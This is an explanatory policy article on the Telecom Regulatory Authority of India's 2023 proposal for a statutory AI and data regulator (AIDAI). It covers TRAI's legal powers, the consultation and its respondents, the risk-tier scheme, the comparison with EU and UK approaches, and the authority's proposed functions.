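# The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's 2023 proposal for a national AI regulator

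## How a telecom regulator came to advise on AI for the whole economy

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), the statutory regulator of the country's telecom and broadcasting companies, proposed a national AI regulator on 20 July 2023. Its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* called for an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India (AIDAI), established by statute, to oversee AI in every sector, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm to people. The government has not set up the authority and has issued national guidelines instead.

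TRAI made its 2023 proposal in response to a 2019 request from the Department of Telecommunications (DoT), which makes telecom policy and licenses operators. The DoT had asked only how AI could improve telecom networks.

### What TRAI can order and what it can only advise

*The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India Act, 1997* made TRAI a legal body separate from DoT, though the central government appoints its chairperson and up to four other members. Under section 11, TRAI sets quality-of-service standards for telecom companies, enforces their licence conditions, settles the terms on which they connect to one another's networks, and can fix the rates they charge. It can also demand information from them, inspect their books and issue directions to them (sections 12 and 13).

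TRAI's other job is to advise the government, on request or on its own initiative. Section 11 lists the subjects for this advice, including licence terms, competition, equipment and spectrum (the radio frequencies that operators use). The broadest item covers the development of telecom technology and "any other matter relatable to telecommunication industry in general". The list does not mention AI or other industries. TRAI also cannot make its advice binding, because section 13 allows it to issue directions only for its regulatory duties.

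Parliament also specified in section 11 that the recommendations "shall not be binding upon the Central Government". If the government provisionally decides to reject or change a recommendation, it must send it back to TRAI, which may reply within fifteen days. The government then makes the final decision. It is required to seek TRAI's advice only on certain questions about new licences, so DoT's request for advice on AI was voluntary.

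The Act sets no deadline for the government to accept a recommendation or send it back. Odisha TV reported a parliamentary committee's draft finding that the time limits fall mostly on TRAI, and that the government can accept, reject or sit on the advice "without citing any tangible reason". Leaving a recommendation pending is easier than rejecting it, which requires a referral back to TRAI. TRAI's own fifteen-day limit for responding also seems flexible in practice. DoT sent back its advice on network authorisations on 3 July 2025, and TRAI lists its response under 13 August, nearly six weeks later.

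### The request of 2019

DoT's question arose from the National Digital Communications Policy of 2018. TRAI had contributed to that policy too. DoT wrote to it for suggestions in August 2017, according to MyGov's *TRAI Invites Inputs for Formulation of National Telecom Policy* (2018), a notice on the government's public consultation site. The policy took effect on 22 October 2018, as Lexplosion noted in *Department of Telecommunications notifies the National Digital Communications Policy -2018*.

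Most of the Department of Telecommunications' *National Digital Communications Policy* (2018) concerns broadband and investment. Its goals for 2022 included a 50 Mbps connection for every citizen and $100 billion of investment in the sector. The policy lists AI with other emerging technologies, such as 5G and cloud computing, under a mission called "Propel India". Clause 2.2(g) of that mission is about using AI and big data to improve "the overall quality of service, spectrum management, network security and reliability".

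On 6 June 2019 DoT wrote to TRAI asking for recommendations on that clause. The request, which TRAI quotes in paragraph 1.11 of the 2023 recommendations, is an engineering question. It contains nothing about bias, privacy, other industries, or who should regulate AI.

The argument for going beyond telecom seems to start with an online conference that TRAI held on 5 and 6 August 2020 with operators, equipment and software suppliers and outside experts. According to TRAI's *Consultation Paper on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022), speakers described future networks as a "cross-sectoral hub for flow of information", which would carry traffic, offer computing power and storage, and help to run AI models (paragraph 1.3.1). On that view, a hospital's or a bank's AI is partly a telecom matter because it may run on a telecom company's equipment.

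The paper came out on 5 August 2022, exactly two years after the conference opened and more than three years after DoT's letter. TRAI said the paper was delayed because the technology was still evolving and because it took time to study practice in other countries, which was at an early stage (paragraph 1.14).

### What NITI Aayog had already advised

While TRAI was preparing its paper, other parts of the government were also working on AI. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads India's AI policy, had set up four AI committees in February 2018. DoT's standards committee published a design for an "Indian Artificial Intelligence Stack", meant for all sectors, in September 2020. The work most directly relevant to TRAI's proposal came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

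NITI Aayog published a national AI strategy in June 2018 and turned to enforcement in 2020. Deccan Herald's *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI* described a draft in which an oversight body might act as an adviser and work with the existing regulators in each sector. NITI Aayog published the finished advice in two parts, with seven principles of responsible AI in February 2021 and a second part on putting them into practice that August.

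TRAI summarised the scheme in its 2022 paper (paragraph 3.5.1). Where an AI application is likely to cause harm, regulators should scrutinise it more closely and make responsible practices compulsory. Where the risk is low, they should keep the burden light and let companies regulate themselves, with some support for transparency and complaint handling. Where the risk is still unknown, they should test the application in a sandbox (a trial under a regulator's supervision) or a controlled deployment, and monitor the results.

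NITI Aayog mostly wanted India's existing regulators to do this, with each continuing to oversee AI in its own field. It also proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology above them, an independent advisory body with members from several disciplines. As TRAI describes it in paragraph 2.55 of the 2023 recommendations, the council would help sector regulators to write their AI policies, carry out research, and draw up model guidelines or ethics reviews. TRAI would keep the idea of grading rules by risk but disagree with NITI Aayog about the institution.

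### How the 2022 paper widened the question

TRAI acknowledged in the consultation paper that DoT's request was mainly about telecom. It then extended the scope fairly modestly beyond that request, to include other matters in which telecom could help other sectors use AI (paragraph 1.3.2).

The forty questions went beyond the scope. Many were about networks, such as which AI applications operators already used, whether 5G would speed adoption, and whether India needed special computing infrastructure for start-ups. Others had no particular link to telecom, such as how to define AI (question 1) or what to do about bias, privacy and unethical use (questions 8 to 10). In a briefing for its members that September, NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, sorted the questions into two themes, AI in telecom and AI across all sectors (NASSCOM, 2022). It remarked that TRAI had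 not explicitly recognised the split, and it put the question of an AI regulator under the cross-sector theme.

In question 11, TRAI asked whether India needed an authority to check compliance with national and sector-specific AI requirements, and whether this should be a body for telecom and information technology or one common to all sectors. It also asked who should sit on the body and what it should do. In question 12, it asked which existing law could provide for such an authority and with what amendments, or whether a new law on AI "is a better option".

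TRAI showed which way it was leaning in paragraph 3.5.3, where it wrote that an authority "may be required" to frame guidelines and oversee compliance, and that, judging by best practice abroad, it seemed "there will be need of a new law". This was an abrupt step, because the previous paragraph had reported NITI Aayog's view that existing regulation should continue for the time being, and TRAI gave no reason why an advisory council would fall short. Its survey of foreign strategies gave mixed support for a new body. Canada, France and Germany had left AI to existing ministries. The United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Saudi Arabia had separate offices, but TRAI described their purpose as the development of AI, which is a different job from checking compliance.

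TRAI also considered giving the regulator a role in data policy. It asked in question 16 how to widen access to the data that developers need for telecom AI models. In question 17 it asked whether the authority from question 11 should also oversee the collection, cataloguing and storage of data, and whether it should produce synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. In question 18 it asked whether the new legal framework should provide for sharing data and making money from it without harming privacy or security. These duties are awkward to combine because the body promoting the use of data would also be checking on the people who use it. In November 2022 TRAI separately proposed a statutory data body, the Data Digitization and Monetization Council (DDMC), which it renamed AIDAI the following year.

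By July 2023 TRAI had replaced the hub argument for the wide scope with a simpler one. It said that AI affects health care, finance, farming and much else, so a framework for telecom "cannot be treated in isolation" (2023 recommendations, paragraphs 1.14 and 1.16). This is a reasonable case for common rules, but a weaker one for having the telecom regulator design them, because the regulator of any other industry that uses AI could make the same argument.

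### Who answered

TRAI first asked for comments by 16 September 2022 and counter-comments, in which respondents answer one another, by 30 September. Respondents wanted more time with such a detailed paper. On 8 September, TRAI moved the dates to 14 and 28 October in a notice titled *Extension of last date to receive comments/counter comments on the consultation paper* (2022). In October, it issued a second notice moving them to 4 and 18 November.

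The 2023 recommendations mention only the earlier extension (paragraph 1.15), which puts the close of comments three weeks too early. TRAI's web page for the consultation paper (2022) gives 4 November as the closing date, and the mobile operator Reliance Jio (2022) dated its comments that day. The October deadlines in the 2023 text therefore look like a mistake.

TRAI counted 22 comments and one counter-comment. Its consultation page has the names of 20 of the commenters:

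| Type of respondent | Names on TRAI's page |
|---|---|
| Telecom operators | Reliance Jio, Bharti Airtel, Vodafone Idea, MTNL, Tata Teleservices, Tata Communications |
| Industry associations | GSMA, Cellular Operators Association of India, Broadband India Forum, BSA (The Software Alliance), NASSCOM with its data security affiliate DSCI |
| Chip makers | Intel, Qualcomm |
| Standards bodies | IEEE Standards Association, IEEE 802 LAN/MAN Standards Committee |
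| Other organisations | Paytm (digital payments), Pratharva & Partners, AIIDE IIT Kanpur with Pinnacle Digital Analytics |
| Individuals | Abhijit Rohi, Priyank Chandra |

Consumer Protection Association Himmatnagar, a consumer group in Gujarat, also submitted *Comments On Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2022), bringing the total to 21 comments. The only counter-comment came from a respondent listed as Vas KSS.

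This is a respectable turnout for a consultation on telecom networks but a thin one for a consultation on a national AI regulator. Apart from Paytm, hardly anyone on the list represents the industries that TRAI later gave as its reason for looking beyond telecom. The list includes no hospital, farmers' organisation or school body, and no regulator from another sector, although a common authority would have changed the work of every such regulator. The paper's title mentions only telecom, which probably contributed to the narrow response.

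TRAI held an open house discussion, a public meeting on the paper, online on 17 February 2023. Five months later it published its recommendations.

### India in July 2023

India had no general law on AI at that point and no data protection act in force. The Information Technology Act of 2000 governed personal data, but TRAI noted that it did not protect it adequately (paragraph 2.56). Parliament passed a data protection bill in August 2023, a few weeks after TRAI reported.

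Existing measures were piecemeal. In 2019 the securities regulator, SEBI, had told stockbrokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report the AI systems they used, so that it could build an inventory and plan later policy. The Indian Council of Medical Research issued ethical guidelines for AI in health care in June 2023, and NASSCOM published voluntary guidelines on generative AI the same month (paragraphs 2.58 and 2.59). SEBI's approach was close to what NITI Aayog had in mind, which was for a sector regulator to find out what AI was in use in its field before deciding on rules.

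TRAI sent its plan to the secretary of the Ministry of Communications, which includes DoT. In the covering letter, TRAI (2023) repeated the question about networks that DoT had asked four years earlier, then explained why it was proposing a common framework for all sectors. But MeitY was responsible for AI policy, so DoT, which received the plan, could not have carried it out alone.

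## How the proposed rules would sort AI uses by risk

TRAI argued for binding rules graded by risk in paragraphs 2.60 to 2.86 of its 2023 recommendations. Most companies and trade associations that answered the consultation thought binding rules were premature, though several agreed that any rules should depend on risk.

### The harms that TRAI described

TRAI wrote that AI systems can pick up bias from their data, because records of creditworthiness, for example, may reflect race, gender, caste and income (paragraph 2.61). They can also be opaque, because their designers cannot be sure how they will behave and companies often keep the algorithms secret. This makes it hard to contest a decision about housing, education or health (2.62). Governments can use AI to track individuals through their messages, phone calls and street cameras (2.63), and anyone can use it to spread falsehoods or make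 deepfakes, realistic forgeries of video and audio (2.64).

TRAI also quoted broader warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the open letter of March 2023 whose signatories wanted a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (2.65 to 2.68). It described no case of harm in India, and its links on opacity lead to foreign stories, such as one about an exam-grading algorithm in England. This is weak evidence for its advice that the government regulate "immediately" (2.71), although TRAI made a fair point that India delivers public services digitally on such a scale that errors could affect a great many people.

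COAI (2022), the association of India's mobile operators, argued that these risks belonged to "any kind of data usage by any digital enterprise" rather than to AI in particular. It also said that biased data would not be an issue in telecom, although a few lines later it explained how a model can copy human bias from its data. TRAI reported the general objection (2.21) without answering it directly. TRAI's point about opacity partly answers it, because a trained model, unlike a conventional program that follows written rules, can treat people differently in ways that nobody chose.

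### Was it too early, and would a data protection law do?

COAI wanted no compliance duties while Indian companies were only beginning to adopt AI, and Reliance Jio warned that early legislation could stifle innovation. TRAI replied, in effect, that the government should act because AI's effects were unpredictable and might reach large numbers of people (2.69). It then cited the same uncertainty as a reason to avoid strict rules (2.83). The two positions are compatible if a regulator starts with light duties and tightens them as it learns, but TRAI did not propose this.

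Several respondents wanted a data protection law first. COAI expected such a law to resolve many of the concerns automatically. The software industry's response, *NASSCOM & DSCI feedback to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI)* (2022), called for a data protection law, then a systematic search for high-risk uses, then a check of existing laws for gaps, and only then any new AI rules.

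TRAI agreed that a data protection law was essential and repeated its 2018 advice on privacy in telecom (2.110 to 2.112). It never explained why the law would not be enough, although its text contains a good reason. A lender can obtain consent for all the data it uses and still run a model that disadvantages a caste. TRAI also reported that the data protection bill would let the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order (2.57). The bill therefore left a gap in protection against government surveillance, which TRAI had listed as one of the main harms, but TRAI did not point this out.

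### Why voluntary rules were not enough

TRAI considered whether industry could regulate itself. It described an ethics programme that the engineering body IEEE launched in 2016, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that large technology companies started. It objected that governments cannot directly enforce voluntary commitments and that it is hard to tell whether companies keep them (2.77). It quoted Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who doubted that any industry had ever "successfully regulated itself entirely" (2.75).

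That is a convincing case against leaving AI wholly to the industry, but some respondents had suggested a mixture of industry and government control. GSMA, in *TRAI Consultation on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunications Sector* (2022), described self-certification by companies with government oversight of high-risk AI. NASSCOM and DSCI mentioned co-regulation, in which industry and government share the work. TRAI does not address either option in its case for regulation.

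### Market failures and legal gaps

COAI wanted regulators to step in only after a "demonstratable market failure" that hurt consumers and clearly came from bias in AI or big data. NASSCOM and DSCI also wanted formal regulation only where a market failure had been identified. BSA (2022), which represents software companies including Microsoft and IBM, instead wanted regulation only where there was a "demonstrated gap" in existing law. GSMA likewise wanted new rules only where existing legislation did not apply.

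The market-failure test works poorly for AI. To trace a refused loan to a biased model, an investigator needs the company's records, and COAI opposed the compliance duties that might produce them. State surveillance is also not a market failure. BSA's test is more reasonable, and TRAI tried to meet it by claiming that many AI risks lie outside every existing regulator's jurisdiction, such as human-machine relationships, biased algorithms and "existential risks from future super-intelligence" (2.78).

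Some of these examples are stronger than others. India had no regulator responsible for the risk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But biased lending is already a matter for the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks. TRAI would have had to show that the Reserve Bank lacked the powers or expertise to deal with it. NASSCOM and DSCI had asked for this kind of study, using finance and health laws as examples, but TRAI did not do one.

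TRAI moved from the claim about gaps to proposing rules for all sectors. It called such rules "a possible option" at the end of paragraph 2.78 and an "urgent need" in 2.79, without giving an argument in between. COAI and GSMA, though critics of TRAI, had helped its case by saying that AI rules should not single out telecom, but they meant this mainly as a reason to leave operators alone for now.

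In *Comments on TRAI Consultation Paper on Leveraging AI and Big Data*, Rohi (2022), a law professor in Mumbai, proposed a statutory regulator for emerging technologies in every sector, with the power to recall systems already in use. Rohi also suggested phasing duties in so that small companies could adjust. TRAI's summary of the answers on risk and regulation (2.21 to 2.25) omits this proposal, which makes the respondents look more uniformly opposed to a regulator than they were.

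### What counts as AI

Many respondents advised against defining AI, and TRAI settled for a loose working description. It described AI as varied technologies that approximate some part of human thinking and learning, using machine learning and "modern data techniques" (2.16). This is adequate for a policy paper, but as law it would leave unclear whether some systems count as AI. One example is a bank's simple points system for scoring borrowers, which may discriminate just as much as a trained model. BSA had argued that people should have the same legal protection whether a person or an automated system makes the decision.

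NASSCOM and DSCI suggested defining the application instead of the technology, and TRAI's scheme largely follows that approach. Their reason was that developers in practice build AI for specific tasks, not as "general-purpose" systems. That reason has become less convincing since they filed it on 4 November 2022, less than four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The three tiers and the matrix

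TRAI worried that some start-ups could not afford to meet one set of requirements for all AI (2.84). It therefore proposed to regulate use cases, meaning particular applications such as deciding who gets a loan, according to their risk. Paragraph 2.85 has three tiers:

- High-risk uses, for example in law enforcement, education, employment, credit and health care, would have to meet mandatory requirements before deployment.
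- Limited-risk uses, such as "talking to a chatbot", would have lighter duties such as transparency.
- Uses with minimal or no risk would have very few rules or none.

For the content of the rules, TRAI turned to the five principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. It set them out in a matrix in paragraph 2.88 and repeated this in the recommendations (2.129):

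| Principle of responsible AI | High-risk use cases (such as a system dealing with the health of the public) | Low-risk use cases (such as a chatbot) |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | ✓ | |
| Human-centred values and fairness | ✓ | |
| Transparency and explainability | ✓ | ✓ |
| Robustness, security and safety | ✓ | |
| Accountability | ✓ | |

TRAI called the matrix "only suggestive". It has two categories where the text has three, and it leaves out minimal-risk uses. Its low-risk column seems to correspond to the text's limited-risk tier, because both use the chatbot as their example. The formal recommendations also omit the explicit requirement to comply before deployment. They would place "legally binding obligations" on high-risk uses (2.124) and apply the principles at every stage from design to refinement (2.129). Applying the principles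 at every stage implies some work before launch but does not clearly require approval.

### Three systems put through the matrix

A bank that uses a trained model to accept or refuse loan applications would have to follow all five principles, because credit is on TRAI's high-risk list. Under the OECD wording that TRAI reproduced (2.42), the bank would have to guard against discrimination, keep its data and decisions traceable, give rejected applicants plain information to challenge the result, and answer for the model's proper functioning. These duties match the harms of bias and opacity well. The bank's duties under "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" are much less clear. It might have to lend to more poor customers, or perhaps just explain how the model benefits society.

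The classification gets harder if the model only produces a score and a loan officer makes the decision. TRAI's reasoning extends to systems "involved in the outcome" (2.84), which would include the model. But its recommendation refers to uses that "directly impact humans" (2.124), and a bank could argue that the officer, not the model, has the direct impact.

A telecom company's chatbot for billing questions is low-risk, so only transparency applies, and the company would at least have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The matrix puts no duty of accountability or security on the company, even if the chatbot wrongly refused a refund or a fraudster used it to get another customer's details. Consumer or data protection law might help the customer, but TRAI proposed a new framework because it considered existing oversight inadequate.

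A chatbot that gives health advice fits both the high-risk category, as a system dealing with public health, and the low-risk category, as a chatbot. TRAI's focus on use cases suggests treating it as high-risk, since the advice can hurt someone whatever the interface. That works for a product that a hospital offers to its patients, but less well for a general chatbot whose users ask about both chest pain and holidays. If the company must treat the whole product as high-risk because of some of the questions, most general chatbots would be high-risk, even though chatbots are TRAI's standard example of low risk.

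### What the scheme leaves open

TRAI left the proposed AIDAI to work out which principles apply to which uses, with public consultation and outside advice (2.88). AIDAI would therefore write the categories, but this leaves open whether the company, AIDAI or the industry's regulator would place a particular product in one. A company that classifies its own product has a reason to choose a lower-risk category, for example by calling a health adviser a chatbot, while a regulator that classifies every product would need a very large staff.

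TRAI gave examples of high-risk AI but no test for identifying it. Its examples are mostly whole fields, such as education and health care, and the risk varies widely within each. Software that reads scans, for instance, poses far more risk than software that plans a hospital's cleaning rota. NASSCOM and DSCI had recommended a single method of risk assessment for all sectors, which would consider both the sector and the intended use, and cited one by Germany's Data Ethics Commission. TRAI noted the idea of a common method (2.25) but did not develop it.

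It is also unclear what a company would have to show. According to paragraph 2.85, no high-risk system should go into use without people "being fully sure" that it is safe and ethical. No test can make anyone fully sure of that for a trained model, so a regulator would have to accept weaker evidence. BSA favoured impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely harms of a system and how to reduce them. TRAI separately discussed technical standards, product testing and accredited laboratories, and thought that health care and the car industry would need their own versions (3.102 to 3.104). But it presented accreditation mainly as a way to help buyers choose products, and did not require a certificate before deployment.

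The empty cells in the low-risk column are the oddest part of the scheme. TRAI sensibly wanted to spare small companies unnecessary work, but it gave no specific reason to drop accountability and security altogether. The OECD principles, as TRAI summarises them, already hold people accountable according to "their roles, the context" and the state of the art (2.42). A company with a simple chatbot could meet modest versions of both duties by naming someone responsible for it and fixing known security flaws. Without any such duty, the company would have less reason to keep records that might show its product belonged in the high-risk column.

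### Foundation models

The gap matters most for foundation models, large models that developers train on huge amounts of data and adapt to many tasks. In its 2022 paper, TRAI mainly asked whether these models would widen access to AI and cut developers' costs (question 26). COAI answered that developers should choose their models freely and that regulators should not prescribe any. TRAI similarly saw no need "at present" for separate rules, because industry would decide how to use the models and the general framework would govern those uses (3.123). AIDAI could review the matter from time to time.

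This is consistent with regulating use cases, and it avoids burdening a developer for every possible use of its model. BSA had similarly argued that developers of general-purpose tools often cannot know how customers will use them, so the customer may be better placed to manage the risk. But some problems begin in the model. If a model readily gives dangerous medical advice, every hospital and start-up that builds on it will have the same flaw, and they may all lack the access needed to find or fix it.

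TRAI's decision is also hard to reconcile with its own case for regulation. To show why India needed AI rules, TRAI cited the open letter and worries about superintelligence. The letter's signatories objected to training more powerful systems, before anyone had put them to a particular use, and much of the worry about superintelligence also concerns systems at that stage. TRAI's proposed rules apply only once there is a use case to classify.

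### The European and British approaches

The tiers closely resemble those in the European Union's draft AI Act of 2021, which TRAI summarised with a chart from the consultancy McKinsey (2.28). As TRAI described it, the draft also put credit scoring and recruitment under high risk and required checks on data, bias and design, while chatbots mainly had to disclose that they were machines (2.29 to 2.31). The biggest difference is that TRAI proposed no bans, while the EU draft had a category of unacceptable risk that included social scoring and live facial recognition by police in public places. TRAI put facial recognition and law enforcement among the uses that need strict compliance (2.84 and 2.85), so the surveillance it had warned about could go ahead if the operator met the requirements.

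The EU adopted the Act in 2024. By then lawmakers had added duties for developers of general-purpose models to the 2021 draft. TRAI had judged such duties unnecessary for India. The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025 and the general-purpose duties that August.

The United Kingdom chose lighter regulation. TRAI reported that the UK government had issued five principles without making them law, and left existing regulators to apply them, at first through guidance and voluntary measures (2.32). The regulators would judge the outcome of each AI application, without assigning a risk level to a whole sector or technology. The United Kingdom still has no general AI law. Reliance Jio wanted a similar approach for India, with existing regulators in charge and an advisory body to help them. TRAI mentioned the British model as an alternative (2.70) but did not explain why it would fail in India.

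## The proposed authority, its powers over AI and data, and the measures for telecom

TRAI wanted a single statutory regulator, AIDAI, to write the risk-based rules for AI. In November 2022, TRAI had proposed an earlier version of this body to digitize paper records and make money from the data.

### From data council to AI regulator

The Data Digitization and Monetization Council (DDMC) comes from TRAI's *Regulatory Framework for Promoting Data Economy Through Establishment of Data Centres* (2022), which TRAI issued on 18 November. TRAI began the work on its own initiative, and most of the document concerns data centres and the networks that deliver web content. TRAI had also asked how to digitise paper records and how to "monetise" data, meaning to earn money or gain other measurable benefits from it. In its response, NASSCOM (2022) urged TRAI to keep to issues that telecom regulation could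 meaningfully address.

TRAI found that the government's data policies overlapped, mostly left out the states and private companies, and were written as if records were already digital (paragraph 2.252 of the 2022 document). No agency checked whether departments had digitised their records, and none looked for better ways to share and sell them. TRAI considered it the government's "duty" to earn revenue from its data, with privacy and security measures in place (2.257). The DDMC would set deadlines for digitisation, design incentives for sharing and selling data, and oversee the whole field (2.258).

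AI was a small part of this plan. The DDMC would set out how to use AI in processing and sharing data, and would study how new technologies affect data ethics. In July 2023 TRAI gave these tasks as its reason for renaming the council AIDAI (2.127). AIDAI's role would be much larger, since it would also regulate systems such as a bank's lending model or a hospital's diagnostic software.

TRAI had wanted DoT, MeitY, and the central and state governments to have representatives on the DDMC. It did not say in 2023 whether they would keep these seats on AIDAI, who would lead the authority, or who would appoint and remove its members.

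### An independent authority inside TRAI

In paragraph 2.126, TRAI called on the government to immediately establish an "independent statutory authority". In the next paragraph, it recommended that "organically the work of AIDAI should be entrusted to TRAI", with changes to the TRAI Act. It argued that too many statutory bodies create "confusion for the sector". It had made the same argument, and suggested itself for the work, when it proposed the DDMC. TRAI left this recommendation out of its press release of 20 July 2023, which may be why many summaries describe AIDAI as simply a new regulator.

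The two paragraphs can be reconciled in two ways. TRAI is already a statutory body, so Parliament could amend its Act to give it powers over AI under the AIDAI name, without creating another organisation. Alternatively, Parliament could set up AIDAI separately and have TRAI's staff run it. TRAI did not say which it meant. Either way, the government appoints TRAI's chairperson and members, and the authority would have to judge the government's own systems, including those the police use. TRAI proposed no extra protection for the authority's independence, such as secure funding or fixed terms.

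The argument about confusion makes sense for telecom operators, which would deal with one regulator instead of two. It does not apply to a bank or a hospital, which would have an additional regulator whether that was AIDAI or TRAI. A better argument is that TRAI already has staff and experience of public consultation, so it could start sooner than a new body. But it would need to hire experts in medicine, credit, education and policing. TRAI was also recommending more power for itself, and it had never directly asked in its consultation questions whether it should be the AI regulator.

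TRAI wanted MeitY to be the "administrative ministry" for AI, the ministry that coordinates the subject within government (2.131). TRAI comes under the Ministry of Communications, so it would regulate AI for one ministry while another administered the TRAI Act. This could work, because TRAI already regulates broadcasting, for which the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting makes policy. But MeitY had little reason to like the arrangement, since it would be only nominally in charge of AI while a regulator under another ministry wrote the rules.

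### What AIDAI would do

TRAI listed 25 functions for AIDAI in paragraph 2.129, in three groups.

The six "regulation making" functions are the core of the proposal. AIDAI would make regulations on AI, define the principles of responsible AI, decide how they apply to uses with different levels of risk, and ensure that they apply from design to refinement. It would also write a model governance framework and model ethical codes for organisations to adopt. The framework and codes sound more like guidance than regulation, and the Singaporean model framework that TRAI described is voluntary (2.47). AIDAI could also regulate any other aspect of AI for the "orderly growth" of the sector and the protection of consumers, which would give it very wide discretion.

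AIDAI would only make recommendations on twelve other matters. Eight are about data, and the rest cover enforcement, new AI technologies, the accreditation of testing laboratories, and the country's needs for computing and training. Some of the wording does not suit an adviser, since AIDAI would be the "apex body" for data, fix deadlines for digitisation and put in place a framework for ethical data use. TRAI copied these tasks from the DDMC and did not explain whether AIDAI's decisions on them would be binding.

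AIDAI "may" take up the remaining seven functions, which include raising public awareness, working with foreign regulators, helping to set technical standards and running regulatory sandboxes. TRAI thought relaxing the rules for sandbox trials would help start-ups whose products do not fit existing regulations (3.64). But a start-up with a new lending model might need relief from the Reserve Bank's rules, which AIDAI could not grant alone.

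Cooperation with sector regulators is on the same optional list. TRAI did not say whose decision would stand if AIDAI and the Reserve Bank disagreed about a lending model, or whether a company that met one regulator's requirements would still have to meet the other's. These conflicts would be common, because many of the high-risk uses TRAI named are in fields that already have a regulator.

### No powers of enforcement

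TRAI mentioned enforcement only in proposing that AIDAI monitor AI applications and make recommendations on the "enforcement framework" for them. It proposed no fines, no power to inspect a system or order its withdrawal, and no way to appeal against AIDAI's decisions. It also named no body to check that high-risk systems met the rules before deployment. TRAI had gone further in its 2022 consultation, where it asked about an authority to "check and ensure compliance".

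TRAI may have expected the law creating AIDAI to settle these matters, which would be normal for policy advice. That law could build on TRAI's own Act, which gives it powers over telecom companies and provides for a specialist tribunal to hear appeals. Parliament would still have to decide how far to extend such powers, for example to hospitals or police forces, and TRAI did not advise on this. The omission is awkward because TRAI rejected self-regulation partly on the ground that governments cannot enforce it (2.77).

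### The Multi Stakeholder Body

Some respondents wanted a non-statutory panel of experts, which they called a Multi-Stakeholders Body, to develop principles for AI after consulting industry (2.22). TRAI kept the name but made the panel an adviser to a statutory regulator. It said the idea came from "many stakeholders" (2.91), although it had earlier attributed it to "a few", who wanted the panel to write the principles itself.

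The government would appoint up to 16 members (2.130):

- one each from DoT, MeitY, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, the Ministry of Home Affairs, the Department of Science and Technology, and the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade;
- four from industry;
- two from academic and research institutes that work on AI;
- a legal expert and a cybersecurity expert;
- up to two other suitable people.

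TRAI's proposal guarantees four seats to industry but none to consumers. The ministries for health, education, labour and finance would have no permanent seats, although TRAI's examples of high-risk AI come largely from their fields. These ministries and the state governments could attend as special invitees. The Home Ministry, which oversees the central police forces, would have a regular seat and could advise on rules for police use of AI. The government could give the two open seats to a consumer group and a patients' group, but TRAI did not ask it to.

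TRAI's other, stronger safeguard would require AIDAI to consult openly on all its regulatory decisions and recommendations (2.132), so people outside the panel could comment on a proposed rule before it took effect. But the 2022 consultation drew few responses from outside the telecom and technology industries, so AIDAI would need to seek out patients, borrowers and workers rather than just publish consultation papers.

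### Why TRAI wanted a statutory body for data

Developers need data to train AI models, and Indian governments hold a great deal of it in scattered systems and different formats. Under a 2012 policy, central government bodies were to share data, but the policy lacked clear legal force and common formats. The resulting open data platform left out the states, local bodies and private companies (2.116).

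MeitY was already working on a replacement, the draft National Data Governance Framework Policy of May 2022. It covered non-personal data and anonymised data, meaning data stripped of details that identify people. An India Data Management Office, within a corporation under MeitY, would set standards and make datasets available to researchers and start-ups. TRAI supported the aims but wanted an independent statutory body to do the work (2.119). It argued that the states, local bodies and private companies had to be brought onto one platform with common rules, and that "only an independent authority" could manage so large a task (2.120).

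AIDAI would recommend how to bring these bodies into the national policy, and how companies and public agencies could digitise, share and make money from their data (2.122). It would also recommend common terms on which industry, universities and start-ups could use government data (2.123). TRAI thought the prospect of income would encourage organisations to take part.

The task is large, but that does not mean a statutory body would do it better. A legal mandate would help if AIDAI could compel a reluctant department to share its data. On these matters, however, it could only recommend, so it would have much the same weakness that TRAI found in the 2012 policy. One respondent pointed out that MeitY's office would already do the proposed work and suggested a coordination mechanism instead of a regulator (2.107). Others warned against overlapping institutions (2.106). TRAI cited the risk of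 having too many bodies when it argued for taking on AIDAI's work itself, but did not treat that risk as a reason to leave the data work with MeitY.

### Selling data and policing its use

AIDAI would promote the sale and sharing of data while also setting ethical rules for its use. Suppose a state health department wanted to sell anonymised hospital records to a company building a diagnostic model. AIDAI might have pressed the department to digitise the records, designed the incentive to sell them and recommended the terms of sale. It would then have to decide whether the use was ethical, even though blocking the sale would undo its own work, and how strictly to regulate the model.

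Some respondents to the 2022 consultation had warned TRAI of a related danger, that monetisation without a strong data protection law might prompt state agencies to collect more data than they needed (2.248 of the 2022 document). TRAI replied that a privacy framework would follow once Parliament passed such a law (2.256), and it expected a separate data protection authority to oversee privacy and security (2.257). But the government had already withdrawn the bill that would have created this authority. Inc42's *TRAI Recommends Apex Body For Data Governance* (2022) noted that TRAI made its proposal just after the government introduced a new draft.

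A separate privacy regulator reduces the conflict, because AIDAI would not be the only check on a sale of personal data. It helps less with anonymised records, which may fall outside data protection law even though a buyer can sometimes identify people by combining them with other information. It also does little about the incentive to collect more data. TRAI and many other regulators both promote an industry and protect its customers, but here the government would earn money from the activity that AIDAI was supposed to police. Leaving the promotion of data sharing with MeitY's office, and only the ethical rules with AIDAI, would have avoided most of the problem.

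DoT has since objected to another part of the 2022 data advice. TRAI's *Response to DoT's Back Reference dated 29.08.2025* (2025) concerns two recommendations, neither about the DDMC, that would let telecom customers share their identity records with other companies, for example when they change operator. According to *TRAI reworks data-sharing proposal for telecom KYC* (Nagar, 2025), DoT argued that this contradicted the existing process for changing operators. TRAI revised one recommendation and repeated the other, which would eventually connect telecom records to a similar consent system in finance. Customers decide who sees their data under this approach, while the DDMC plan mostly concerned what governments and companies would do with data.

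### The measures for telecom, computing and skills

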